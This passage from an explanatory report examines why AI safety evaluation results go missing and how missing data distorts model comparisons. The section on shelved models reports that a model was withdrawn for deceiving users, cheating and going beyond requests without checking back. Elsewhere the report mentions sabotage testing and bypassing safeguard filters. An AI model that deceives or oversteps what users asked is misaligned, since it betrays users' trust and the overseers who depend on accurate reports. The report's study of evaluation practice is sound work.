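| Grey-box | Also use some extras, such as a version without safeguards or a record of the model's reasoning | What happens inside the model |
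| White-box | Also study and modify the model's weights, the numbers that training produces | How the developer trained the model, unless it shares that too |

Access to a version without safeguards makes a large difference to tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model can complete 60% of a set of software exploits but a filter blocks nine in ten attempts, a black-box tester would record a success rate of 6%. A much weaker model that has no filter and can complete only 6% of the exploits would get the same score. The two models are equally risky only until someone bypasses the filter or steals the weights, after which the first can complete ten times as many of the exploits as the second.

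AISI tested both Astra models on Zero Energy with the filters turned off. Tests with the filters on are also useful, because they measure what an ordinary user could get the model to do. An evaluator that can run both kinds of test can work out how much of the protection comes from the filters.

Evaluators can also be limited by time, as METR was with its ten business days on Mythos 5.1. Short evaluations are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every thousand runs, an evaluator with time for 200 runs has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), compared with 95% for 3,000 runs. "We saw no sabotage" is therefore much weaker evidence after a week of testing than after three months, though a system card may report both in the same words.

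A short access period also limits *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools and fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators usually need several attempts to find a set-up in which a new model works well. A low score after a few days may mean only that they hadn't found one yet, so it is safer to treat the score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

Information from the developer, such as the benchmark scores Anthropic gave METR, can make up for some of what is lost. But an evaluator that works from a developer's figures inherits any mistakes in them and can't easily discover what the developer left out.

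The last restriction comes after the testing. A developer may require the evaluator to show it a draft before publication, and it can have good reasons for doing so. A report on a model's hacking skills could contain trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker. How much the public loses depends on the terms:

- If the developer can only correct factual errors, the public loses nothing.
- If it can delay publication, the result may arrive too late for customers and regulators who have to decide at launch.
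- If it can remove passages, readers may lose the evidence behind a conclusion and have to take the conclusion on trust.
- If it can block publication altogether, readers may never find out that a test took place.

Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. METR mentioned a source it couldn't describe, so readers at least know that its judgement on Mythos 5.1 rests partly on something they can't see. Readers could also weigh other evaluations better if evaluators routinely stated the conditions they had worked under.

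An evaluator that depends on a developer for access to its next model also has a reason to soften its report on the current one. This pressure is hard to observe because an evaluator that softened a report would be unlikely to disclose it. AISI's recent record is mildly reassuring. It published its unflattering findings about Astra on 28 September, a few days after news of the White House request, when it had the most to lose by annoying OpenAI. OpenAI evidently kept cooperating, since AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't arrange.

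### Models that anyone can test

None of these restrictions apply once a developer releases a model's weights. Anybody with enough computing power can download them, test the model as much and for as long as they like, and publish the results without asking. They can also train away the model's refusals to see what it can do without them, so they don't need a special version from the developer. Gaikwad could test a small Llama model without Meta's help, but only Anthropic's approved partners could have done the same with Mythos 5.1 in September.

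Outsiders can test many closed models as paying customers, as they have often done with GPT-4. But to study a closed model without its safeguards, or before its release, they have to ask the developer for access.

Unequal access makes it risky to compare models by counting their known failures. Suppose an open model and a closed model each have 20 serious flaws, and each team of testers has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. One team gets access to the closed model and finds two flaws on average. Ten teams download the open model. The chance that all ten miss a particular flaw is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so together they find about 13 of the 20. The open model has more than six times as many known flaws, even though the two models are equally safe.

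Dividing the number of flaws by the number of teams doesn't fix the comparison. The open model now looks safer, with 1.3 flaws per team against 2 for the closed one, because the ten teams often find the same flaws and each new team adds fewer than the one before.

Counting flaws on equal terms also leaves out a disadvantage of open models. Criminals as well as researchers can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights once they are public. An open model and a closed one with identical flaws may therefore pose different risks.

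A fairer comparison gives both models the same tests, the same number of attempts and the same treatment of safeguards. AISI's table of cheating rates came close to this for five closed models, which was possible only because OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the institute access.

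## How do cost and developers' choices decide which results appear?

An evaluator with access to a model still has to pay for the tests. Multiple-choice questions are cheap, but some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, only show up when a model works as an *agent*. An agent takes many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A single task can take hundreds of steps, and the evaluator pays for the computing power each one uses.

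### What the tests cost

Most published prices are for tests of general ability. A hacking test of the same length should cost about the same, because the price depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. The table's agent figures come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and the last row comes from METR (2026).

| Test | What it covers | Cost |
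|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | One agent on 102 science tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| GAIA | One agent on general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | about $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard, eight runs each | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $320,000 |
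| Novice biology trial | 153 people over eight weeks | $1.9 million |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public project that runs many agents under standard conditions. Its paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports average costs per evaluation from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a total cost of about $46,000 for a slightly later set of 242 runs, or about $190 a run.

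Repeating each test multiplies these costs, but a single run can be misleading. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. The agent could evidently do some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, and a single run doesn't show which are which.

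Many evaluators use only one run anyway. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) suggests that OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, did so because a run can cost thousands of dollars per model. OSWorld also had more than 300 separate tasks, so luck would largely average out. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard instead paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability. That should make its existing results more trustworthy, but newer models will have no results there until it resumes.

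### Who can't afford which results

Evaluators with small budgets leave out the most expensive models first. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks about the Earth and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $43 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Fable 5 also scored highest of the ten models priced, so the models these evaluators skip are likely to include the most capable ones. Price is an imperfect guide to ability, though, since DeepSeek V4 Flash cost only $44 and scored 74, compared with 85 for Fable 5.

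The cost of evaluation mostly burdens researchers outside the developers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising prices can strain small academic groups, especially if they need to run several models or benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) prices one pass of a software-engineering benchmark at over $2,200 on the most expensive of three leading models, and a project may need dozens of passes. These sums would be tiny for a developer spending billions on computing.

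Evaluators can save the least money on the hardest tests. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing needed for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench for groups that couldn't afford the full one, but it skips running the agent's code, so its results belong in a different column of the coverage table.

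Uplift trials cost the most, because they need people. In the trial that METR describes, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

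The result was reassuring, and benchmarks alone would not have shown it, because OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When an expensive test is missing, readers can therefore miss good news as well as bad. But the trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

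METR argues that money isn't the main obstacle to such trials. The trial's $1.9 million cost is comparable to that of creating leading biology benchmarks (an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench). Skilled staff are harder to find, and this trial took four people more than a year. METR's argument seems right for a large AI company or a government institute, but a university group would probably run out of money first.

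### Which tests to run

Even a developer that can afford any test has to choose which ones to run and report. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about biological risk. As of June 2025, Anthropic had reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, in less detail. Google DeepMind and Meta had reported even less. Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any such evaluations.

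The mix of tests also varied, with automatically graded questions making up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Results on these questions are the easiest to compare between companies. Most of the other evaluations were in-house exercises. Ho and Berg note that we rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's test. For example, nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini would have performed in Anthropic's trial of how much a model helps people acquire a bioweapon.

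They also point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because an alarming result brings extra safety work. False alarms strengthen this incentive. If each test has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, a developer that runs four independent tests has a 34% chance of at least one, and a developer that runs ten has a 65% chance, so the more careful company is more likely to have something worrying in its system card. This doesn't prove that the silent companies were avoiding bad news, since some may have given biology a low priority.

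### Results with and without safeguards

Developers, like outside evaluators, can test a model without its safeguards or with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call these *pre-mitigation* and *post-mitigation* evaluations in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Their group, FAR.AI, reviewed six developers' public reports, mostly on models from 2024, and found that the companies rarely published both types of evaluation.

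OpenAI published results for o1 both with safeguards and for versions that seldom refused requests. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but did not report results for the safeguarded versions. Google reported results only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, so readers could not compare Claude and Gemini under the same conditions. Meta's public disclosure on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that didn't make clear which kind of model the company had tested. Alibaba briefly reported how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek's document for V3 included no safety evaluation.

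Bowen and colleagues then showed how much the choice could matter. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate four models' dangerous knowledge. They could not test versions without safeguards, but the models almost never refused questions in this format. To test the safeguards, they had a language model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. The figures are approximate.

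| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would rate o1 and GPT-4o as equally dangerous, and someone who saw only the last column would rate o1 as safe as Claude and Gemini. Together, the columns show that o1 knew a lot but usually refused, while GPT-4o knew about as much and was far more willing to help.

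Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 50% and 15% across 39 requests, but the gap between 10% and 15% is only two requests. The multiple-choice scores are minimum estimates because a version trained without safeguards might have scored higher.

Publishing only one kind of result can be reasonable. If a model can't help with a weapon even when it doesn't refuse, its refusals make little difference to the danger it poses. A developer with good evidence of that might see no reason to test the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reply that the same safeguards may be needed for a more capable model next year, so it is better to learn early whether they work.

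### How hard to try

The result of a capability test also depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into elicitation. One simple measure of effort is the limit on how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may read and write during a task. AISI raised this limit in *More compute, more capability* and found that about 8% of its narrow hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Some needed up to 50 million.

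A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete it with more tokens.

The token budget can greatly change a headline number. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, the estimate is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so two evaluators could honestly publish either number for the same model.

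Newer models also gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so testing with a small budget makes progress look slower than it is. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in AISI's estimates was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Larger budgets don't help with every kind of task, however. On the medical test HealthBench, extra tokens made no difference once the models had used their normal amount.

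Evaluations commonly use small token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and describes this as ten to a thousand times the usual default. Cost is an obvious reason, and AISI describes a trade-off between underestimating a model and paying for tokens that add nothing. Developers also have little commercial reason to spend more on a hacking test, and they can end up with a reassuring result just by keeping the default settings.

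### Which version and which runs to report

Developers usually end up with several versions of a model that differ slightly in their final training. If they test all of them and publish only the best score, that score will tend to be too high. The best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It measures what people like and has no direct bearing on safety.

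*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory testing private models.

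To see how much luck affected the scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction, so the first gap is well within the range of chance. A developer can therefore get a higher score without improving its model, by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better result.

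The size of the gain is in dispute. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, and their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points for testing ten variants and about 50 for testing 20. LMArena, which operates the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

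The disagreement is mostly about that spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten variants will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A gain of 100 points from picking the best of ten therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 11 points from picking the best of 50 implies about 5. A small spread is plausible if the variants are equally good and differ only by luck. If some are really better, the spread is larger, but part of the winner's higher score then reflects real quality.

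LMArena also said that its rules for testing before release had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

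LMArena is probably right that fresh votes remove the luck from the winner's score, but the scores of variants that stay private are still missing. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, made a similar objection to the Arena's first response. He thought hiding the other scores encouraged developers to game the leaderboard and deprived the public of useful evidence about how well those developers build models.

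The same selection would work on a safety test. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, a single run of a 200-request test would give a rate of about 10%, but the lowest rate from ten runs would average about 7%, even if every run was conducted honestly. The Arena findings don't show that any developer has done this with safety results, but readers couldn't tell from a system card unless it included the number of runs.

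### Are the published numbers accurate?

To check whether developers make up good scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI ran the test itself on eight models and compared its scores with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
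| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant. The Mistral score came from a third party that the company endorsed, so it isn't really self-reported. Six of the other seven developers published slightly higher scores than Epoch AI got. Across all seven, the published scores were an average of 1.1 points higher, which is only about one standard error above zero and could easily be due to chance.

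The check would have caught gross exaggeration, but it could have missed a score inflated by less than about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model. It also covered only one benchmark and one model per developer, the best performer that Epoch AI had tested. Anyone can rerun GPQA, so a developer that lied about its score would risk exposure. That risk is lower for the many safety tests that use private questions or a version of the model that outsiders can't get.

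Even so, the result makes fabrication a less likely explanation for a misleading record. Meta's published GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was close to Epoch AI's, although Meta had tested 27 variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer can report each number accurately and still give a slanted picture by choosing which ones to publish.

### Models that never come out

A developer that finds a serious problem can also decide not to release the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what users asked without checking back for further directions.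 Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

Shelving the model was good for customers, and OpenAI said publicly what had gone wrong. But a coverage table usually lists only released models, so a model that fails badly enough to be shelved is left out. Suppose a developer trains four models, which deceive users in 4%, 5%, 15% and 5% of tests, and releases all but the third. The public sees only 4%, 5% and 5%, and might conclude that the company reliably keeps deception low, without knowing that one training run in four produced a much more deceptive model. That missing result matters for predicting how the next model will behave.

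A shelved model can also matter because staff may still use it inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe whether a model stayed in the company or went to users. Outsiders who only see results for released models can't check whether this is true of the models that stay in the company.

### When to publish

Some tests take too long for their results to appear at launch. METR's post says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The novice trial ran for eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Its results appeared in February 2026 and describe models from mid-2025. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model. Late results would then still be useful if the company can tighten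 the safeguards on a model it has already released, which isn't possible once it has published the weights.

System cards also change after publication. The change log in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra records that the company removed a chart comparing two metrics to reduce confusion and added examples of behaviour that its tests had flagged. Without a change log, readers might never notice that a result had been removed.

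### Innocent reasons for leaving a result out

Some tests have become too easy, like the prompt-injection tests that OpenAI dropped. Ho and Berg found three biology benchmarks that were the most common in system cards, and by June 2025 the best models were close to full marks on all but the Virology Capabilities Test. They argue that a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model poses little extra risk, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. Once every new model scores high, readers lose little information when a developer drops the test.

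A developer may have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as the exact tasks in a bioweapons exercise or the steps on which a model was most useful. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt that it explains everything missing. In its card for Claude Opus 4, for instance, Anthropic set a threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic didn't explain in the card whether scores could exceed 100%, though publishing the maximum possible score would not have helped an attacker.

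Developers also replace old tests with better ones, as OpenAI did with some of its alignment tests in September, and this leaves earlier models without comparable scores. To get those scores, a developer has to run the new test on each earlier model and pay for the computing time, even though it may no longer sell those models.

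## When do missing results distort a comparison?

Whether a missing result distorts a comparison depends on why it is missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that grew out of *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to be missing.

### Random and non-random gaps

Let *seen* be the published results and other public facts, such as release dates and prices, and let *unseen* be the missing results. Let R be the pattern of filled and empty cells. P(R | seen, unseen) is then the probability of that pattern given both.

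- Results are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if the gaps have nothing to do with any result, so that P(R | seen, unseen) = P(R). A computer fault that wipes out a random tenth of the cells leaves gaps like this.
- Results are *missing at random* (MAR) if the gaps depend only on information that can be seen, so that P(R | seen, unseen) = P(R | seen). An example is an evaluator that runs a costly test only on models with high published scores on a cheap one.
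- Results are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the gaps depend on the unseen results themselves, even after allowing for everything that can be seen. P(R | seen, unseen) then can't be reduced to P(R | seen). A developer that publishes only its good scores leaves gaps of this kind.

"Missing at random" (MAR) is a confusing name, because MAR gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose an evaluator gives 20 models a cheap quiz, then runs an expensive hacking test on all ten models that did well and on five chosen at random from the ten that did badly. The strong models complete 50% of the hacking tasks on average and the weak ones 10%. The 15 tested models average about 37%, but all 20 would average 30%. Because the quiz scores are public, anyone can correct the error by weighting the two groups equally, since each contains ten models.

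Rubin worked out when this kind of correction is enough. His result applies to likelihood and Bayesian methods, which judge possible explanations by how probable they make the published data. These methods can ignore the reasons for the gaps if the gaps are MAR and if the parameters describing the gaps are separate from those describing the scores. The probability of what the reader sees then splits in two:

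P(seen, R) = P(seen | θ) × P(R | seen, ψ)

Here θ describes the scores and ψ describes which results are missing. Only P(seen | θ) contains θ, so an analyst estimating the scores can ignore the rest of the expression. When results are missing not at random (MNAR), the two parts can't be separated this way, because the chance that a result is missing depends on unseen results, which depend on θ.

Statisticians call gaps that meet these conditions *ignorable*. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) warn in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that people can mistake the term for permission to forget that data are missing. It means only that the analyst needn't model why they are missing. The analyst still has to use the observed data, such as the quiz scores. A plain average of the published results is safe in general only under MCAR.

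Seaman and colleagues also found that writers use MAR in two senses, to describe either the gaps that occurred or all the gaps that could have occurred. A developer might plan to hide any failure rate above 50%, but find none and publish everything. Its average would be correct this time, but the policy would still matter to someone who plans to rely on its tables for years, because it could hide later results.

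### Which causes leave which kind of gap

The causes of missing results described earlier don't map neatly onto the three classes, because the same cause can work in different ways.

| Cause | What usually decides whether a result is missing | Usual class | When the gap is MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The listed price of the test or model | MAR (MCAR if the money runs out at an arbitrary point) | The bill depends on how well the model does |
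| Blanket government rule | The release date and the developer's country | MAR | Officials take longer over models with worrying results |
| Withholding of bad scores | The score | MNAR | Always |

Cost is the least obvious of these causes. A weak agent may give up on a hacking task after ten steps, while a strong one keeps going for hundreds. An evaluator that stops every run at a fixed spending limit will therefore lose results mainly for strong agents. If the evaluator instead decides in advance to skip models above a certain list price, the results could be missing at random (MAR), because list prices are public. This also requires that tested and untested models at the same price be equally likely to do well.

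Gaps within a single test raise the same problem. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three kinds of gap in models' answers to individual questions. It lists safety refusals as a source of MCAR gaps, and questions that trigger safety mechanisms as a source of MNAR gaps. For a safety test, MNAR is surely the better label, because when a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure causes the gap.

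### Two developers and ten tests

In this invented example, developers A and B run the same ten safety tests and record a failure rate for each, which is the percentage of prompts on which the model behaves unsafely. A publishes every rate, but B publishes only those under 25%.

| Test | A | B, published | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
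| 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | missing | 30 |
| 7 | 25 | missing | 40 |
| 8 | 30 | missing | 50 |
| 9 | 30 | missing | 55 |
| 10 | 40 | missing | 65 |
| Mean | 20 | 12 | 30 |

The quickest comparison uses a *complete-case average*, the mean of whatever each developer has published. It gives 20 for A and 12 for B, so B looks much safer, although B's model actually fails 1.5 times as often as A's. The method assumes MCAR, which here means that B's five published tests are a fair sample of the ten. If B had picked five tests at random, the chance of getting an average of 12 would have been 1 in 252.

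A *shared-test comparison* uses only the tests both developers have published. On tests 1 to 5, A averages 11 and B averages 12. This comparison removes the advantage B gained by reporting only on easy tests, and it ranks the developers correctly. But it makes them look almost equal, and the whole difference comes from test 5. The result applies to all ten tests only if the gap between the developers is about the same on the tests B left out.

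Comparing models only on tests they all completed works well when few results are missing. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, is missing 1.15% of its outputs. Most of the missing outputs are from three models, and GPT-5.6 Luna has none for six of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios. When the analysis used only scenarios that all 18 models had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places, each within its published margin of error, and the top and bottom stayed the same. The error could be much larger when half of B's results are missing.

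*Imputation* fills the empty cells with estimates. B does one point worse than A on the shared tests, so an analyst might add one point to A's rates on tests 6 to 10. B's estimated rates are then 21, 26, 31, 31 and 41, and its overall mean is 21. Fitting a straight line to the five shared tests, so that B's disadvantage can grow on harder tests, gives a mean of 23.6. Both estimates are better than 12 but still well below 30.

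This kind of imputation assumes MAR and that the pattern on easy tests continues on hard ones. A failed no more than 15% of the time on any shared test, so the analyst is guessing how B would behave on tests where A failed 20% to 40% of the time. A more careful version, *multiple imputation*, fills each missing cell several times with different plausible values to show how uncertain the total is. It usually assumes MAR too, so it can give a narrow range around the wrong answer.

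### Why the published data can't settle the question

B may have hidden its bad scores, or it may have run only the tests on which A had already published a failure rate under 20%, perhaps because it had the resources for only the easier ones. In the second case, the gaps would be MAR, because A's rates are public. Tests 6 to 10 would be empty and all 15 published numbers would be the same in both cases, so no calculation with those numbers can show which is true.

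Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved a general version of this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Suppose an analyst fits an MNAR model to a set of published data. The fitted model can be written as three parts multiplied together:

P(R) × P(seen | R) × P(unseen | seen, R)

Analysts can check only P(R) and P(seen | R) against the published data. P(unseen | seen, R) describes results that outsiders don't have, so it comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with P(unseen | seen), which assumes the unseen results follow the same pattern whether or not they are missing. The new model is MAR and fits the published data exactly as well as the original, but it can predict very different values for the missing results.

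An analyst can still test MAR against a particular MNAR model, but the result relies on the assumption that the MNAR model has the right form, which the data can't confirm.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey taken about a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they supported independence or whether they would vote. Not voting counted as a no, so the government needed to know how many people would both turn out and vote yes.

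| Method | Estimated yes share |
|---|---|
| Drop everyone with an incomplete answer | 92.8% |
| Assume MAR, using the two main questions | 89.2% |
| Assume MAR, with a third question on secession | 88.3% |
| One MNAR model | 78.2% |
| Count every "don't know" as a no, then as a yes | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Plebiscite result | 88.5% |

Dropping the incomplete answers gave a higher figure than counting every undecided person as a yes. This can happen because some of the people dropped had already answered no to one of the questions. The estimates that assumed answers were missing at random (MAR) came very close to the real result. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis, which seems reasonable for an opinion survey. It is weaker support for using MAR on system cards, because developers have usually seen a score before they decide whether to publish it.

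### Bounds and tipping points

We can avoid guessing why results are missing by calculating the best and worst they could be. Failure rates lie between 0% and 100%, so B's mean would be 6% if it failed none of the prompts on its five missing tests, and 56% if it failed all of them. These limits are often called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski. They assume only that the published numbers are correct, so they hold under MCAR, MAR and MNAR.

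But the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Their width is the share of missing results times the width of the scale, so if five of ten tests are missing on a scale of 0 to 100, the range is 50 points wide. A's mean of 20 lies inside B's range, so the bounds can't show whether A or B is safer. In the survey of launch reports by Reuel and colleagues, at least 72% of the cells had no concrete result, which would make the range for an average score on the same scale at least 72 points wide.

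Bounds are much more useful when few results are missing. If B had hidden only its worst result, the 65% on test 10, a reader would know that B's mean was between 23.5 and 33.5. Any value in that range is worse than A's mean of 20, so the reader could rank the two developers without the missing result.

Extra knowledge also narrows the bounds. If B admitted that it published only rates under 25%, each missing rate would be at least 25%, and B's mean would lie between 18.5% and 56%. Most of that range is worse than A's mean, but B could still be slightly better.

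A *tipping-point analysis* calculates how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. B's five published rates add up to 60. Its five unpublished rates would have to add up to 140, an average of 28, for B to match A's total of 200. B is therefore worse than A if its unpublished rates average more than 28, and their true average is 48.

The analysis assumes nothing about the missing results, so the reader has to judge whether they are likely to fall above or below 28. A averaged 29 on the same five tests, so B would have to beat A on these unpublished tests just to equal it overall, despite doing slightly worse than A on the published ones. That is possible, but it would be strange to withhold results that compared well with A's.

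### Selection models and pattern-mixture models

A *selection model* describes how the chance of publication depends on the result. The best-known one comes from the economist James Heckman, and Howe (2026) explains and tests it in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*. It has one equation for the score and another for whether the score appears, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. In the simplest case, with nothing else known about the tests, it gives:

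average published score = true average + ρ × σ × λ

The correlation ρ is negative if high failure rates tend to stay private. The standard deviation of the scores is σ. The last term, λ, increases as publication becomes less likely, from about 0.35 if 80% of results are published to 0.80 if half are and 1.75 if only 10% are.

B published half of its results, so λ is 0.80. Suppose the analyst knows that σ is about 20 points. If ρ is 0, the estimate of B's true average is 12, the same as its published average. If ρ is −0.5, the estimate rises to 20, level with A. If ρ is −1, so that the score alone decides what gets published, it rises to 28. That last estimate is close to the truth, but the analyst had to supply both ρ and σ. B's published rates can't be used to estimate σ directly, because the high ones are missing and the rest have a spread of only about 5.

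In practice, an analyst would estimate ρ and σ from the data. This works well if there is an *instrument*, something that affects whether a result appears but not the result itself. Without an instrument, the estimate depends on the assumption that the unexplained parts of both equations follow a bell curve.

Howe used simulated data to measure how much the instrument matters. He tested intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, in cases where results rarely appeared and were strongly linked to publication. With one version of the Heckman correction, the intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time with an instrument and 40.3% without. Reweighting the published results by their exact chance of being published, a standard remedy for MAR gaps, raised this only to 43.1%.

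Howe then applied the model to real tables of benchmark scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers. He had no instrument, and in 8 of 13 attempts the estimated correlation went to its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other estimates differed in sign, for example 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe suggests that conference page limits or the release dates of datasets could serve as instruments. For safety tests, a temporary government rule might work if officials applied it without regard to how well the models were likely to do.

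The British statistician John Copas developed a related model for combining published studies. It assumes that more precise studies are more likely to be published, and that the chance of publication may also depend on a study's result. Analysts usually can't tell from the data how strong the selection is, so they try a range of values and report how the conclusion changes. This *sensitivity analysis* seems to suit a short table of safety scores better than a single corrected estimate would.

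A *pattern-mixture model* gives published and unpublished results separate averages and combines them in proportion to their numbers, rather than modeling how the score affects publication. B's overall average is half of 12 plus half of its unpublished average. The published data contain no information about the unpublished average, so the analyst has to assume how it compares with a known value.

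The imputation that added one point to A's rates put B's unpublished average at 30. An analyst can shift that figure up or down:

| Shift from the imputed average | Unpublished average | B's overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 16 |
| −2 | 28 | 20 |
| 0 | 30 | 21 |
| +10 | 40 | 26 |
| +18 | 48 | 30 |

The size of the shift is easier to debate because it is in ordinary units. Few readers have an opinion on whether ρ is −0.5 or −0.8, but a biosecurity expert may well have one on whether hidden failure rates are ten points worse than predicted. Sometimes the direction of the shift is enough to settle the comparison. If B's hidden results are no better than the imputed ones, B's mean is at least 21, and A is safer whatever the size of the shift. Whether missing results justify that assumption depends on the developer's motives and on what else it has published.

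### Ranking many models at once

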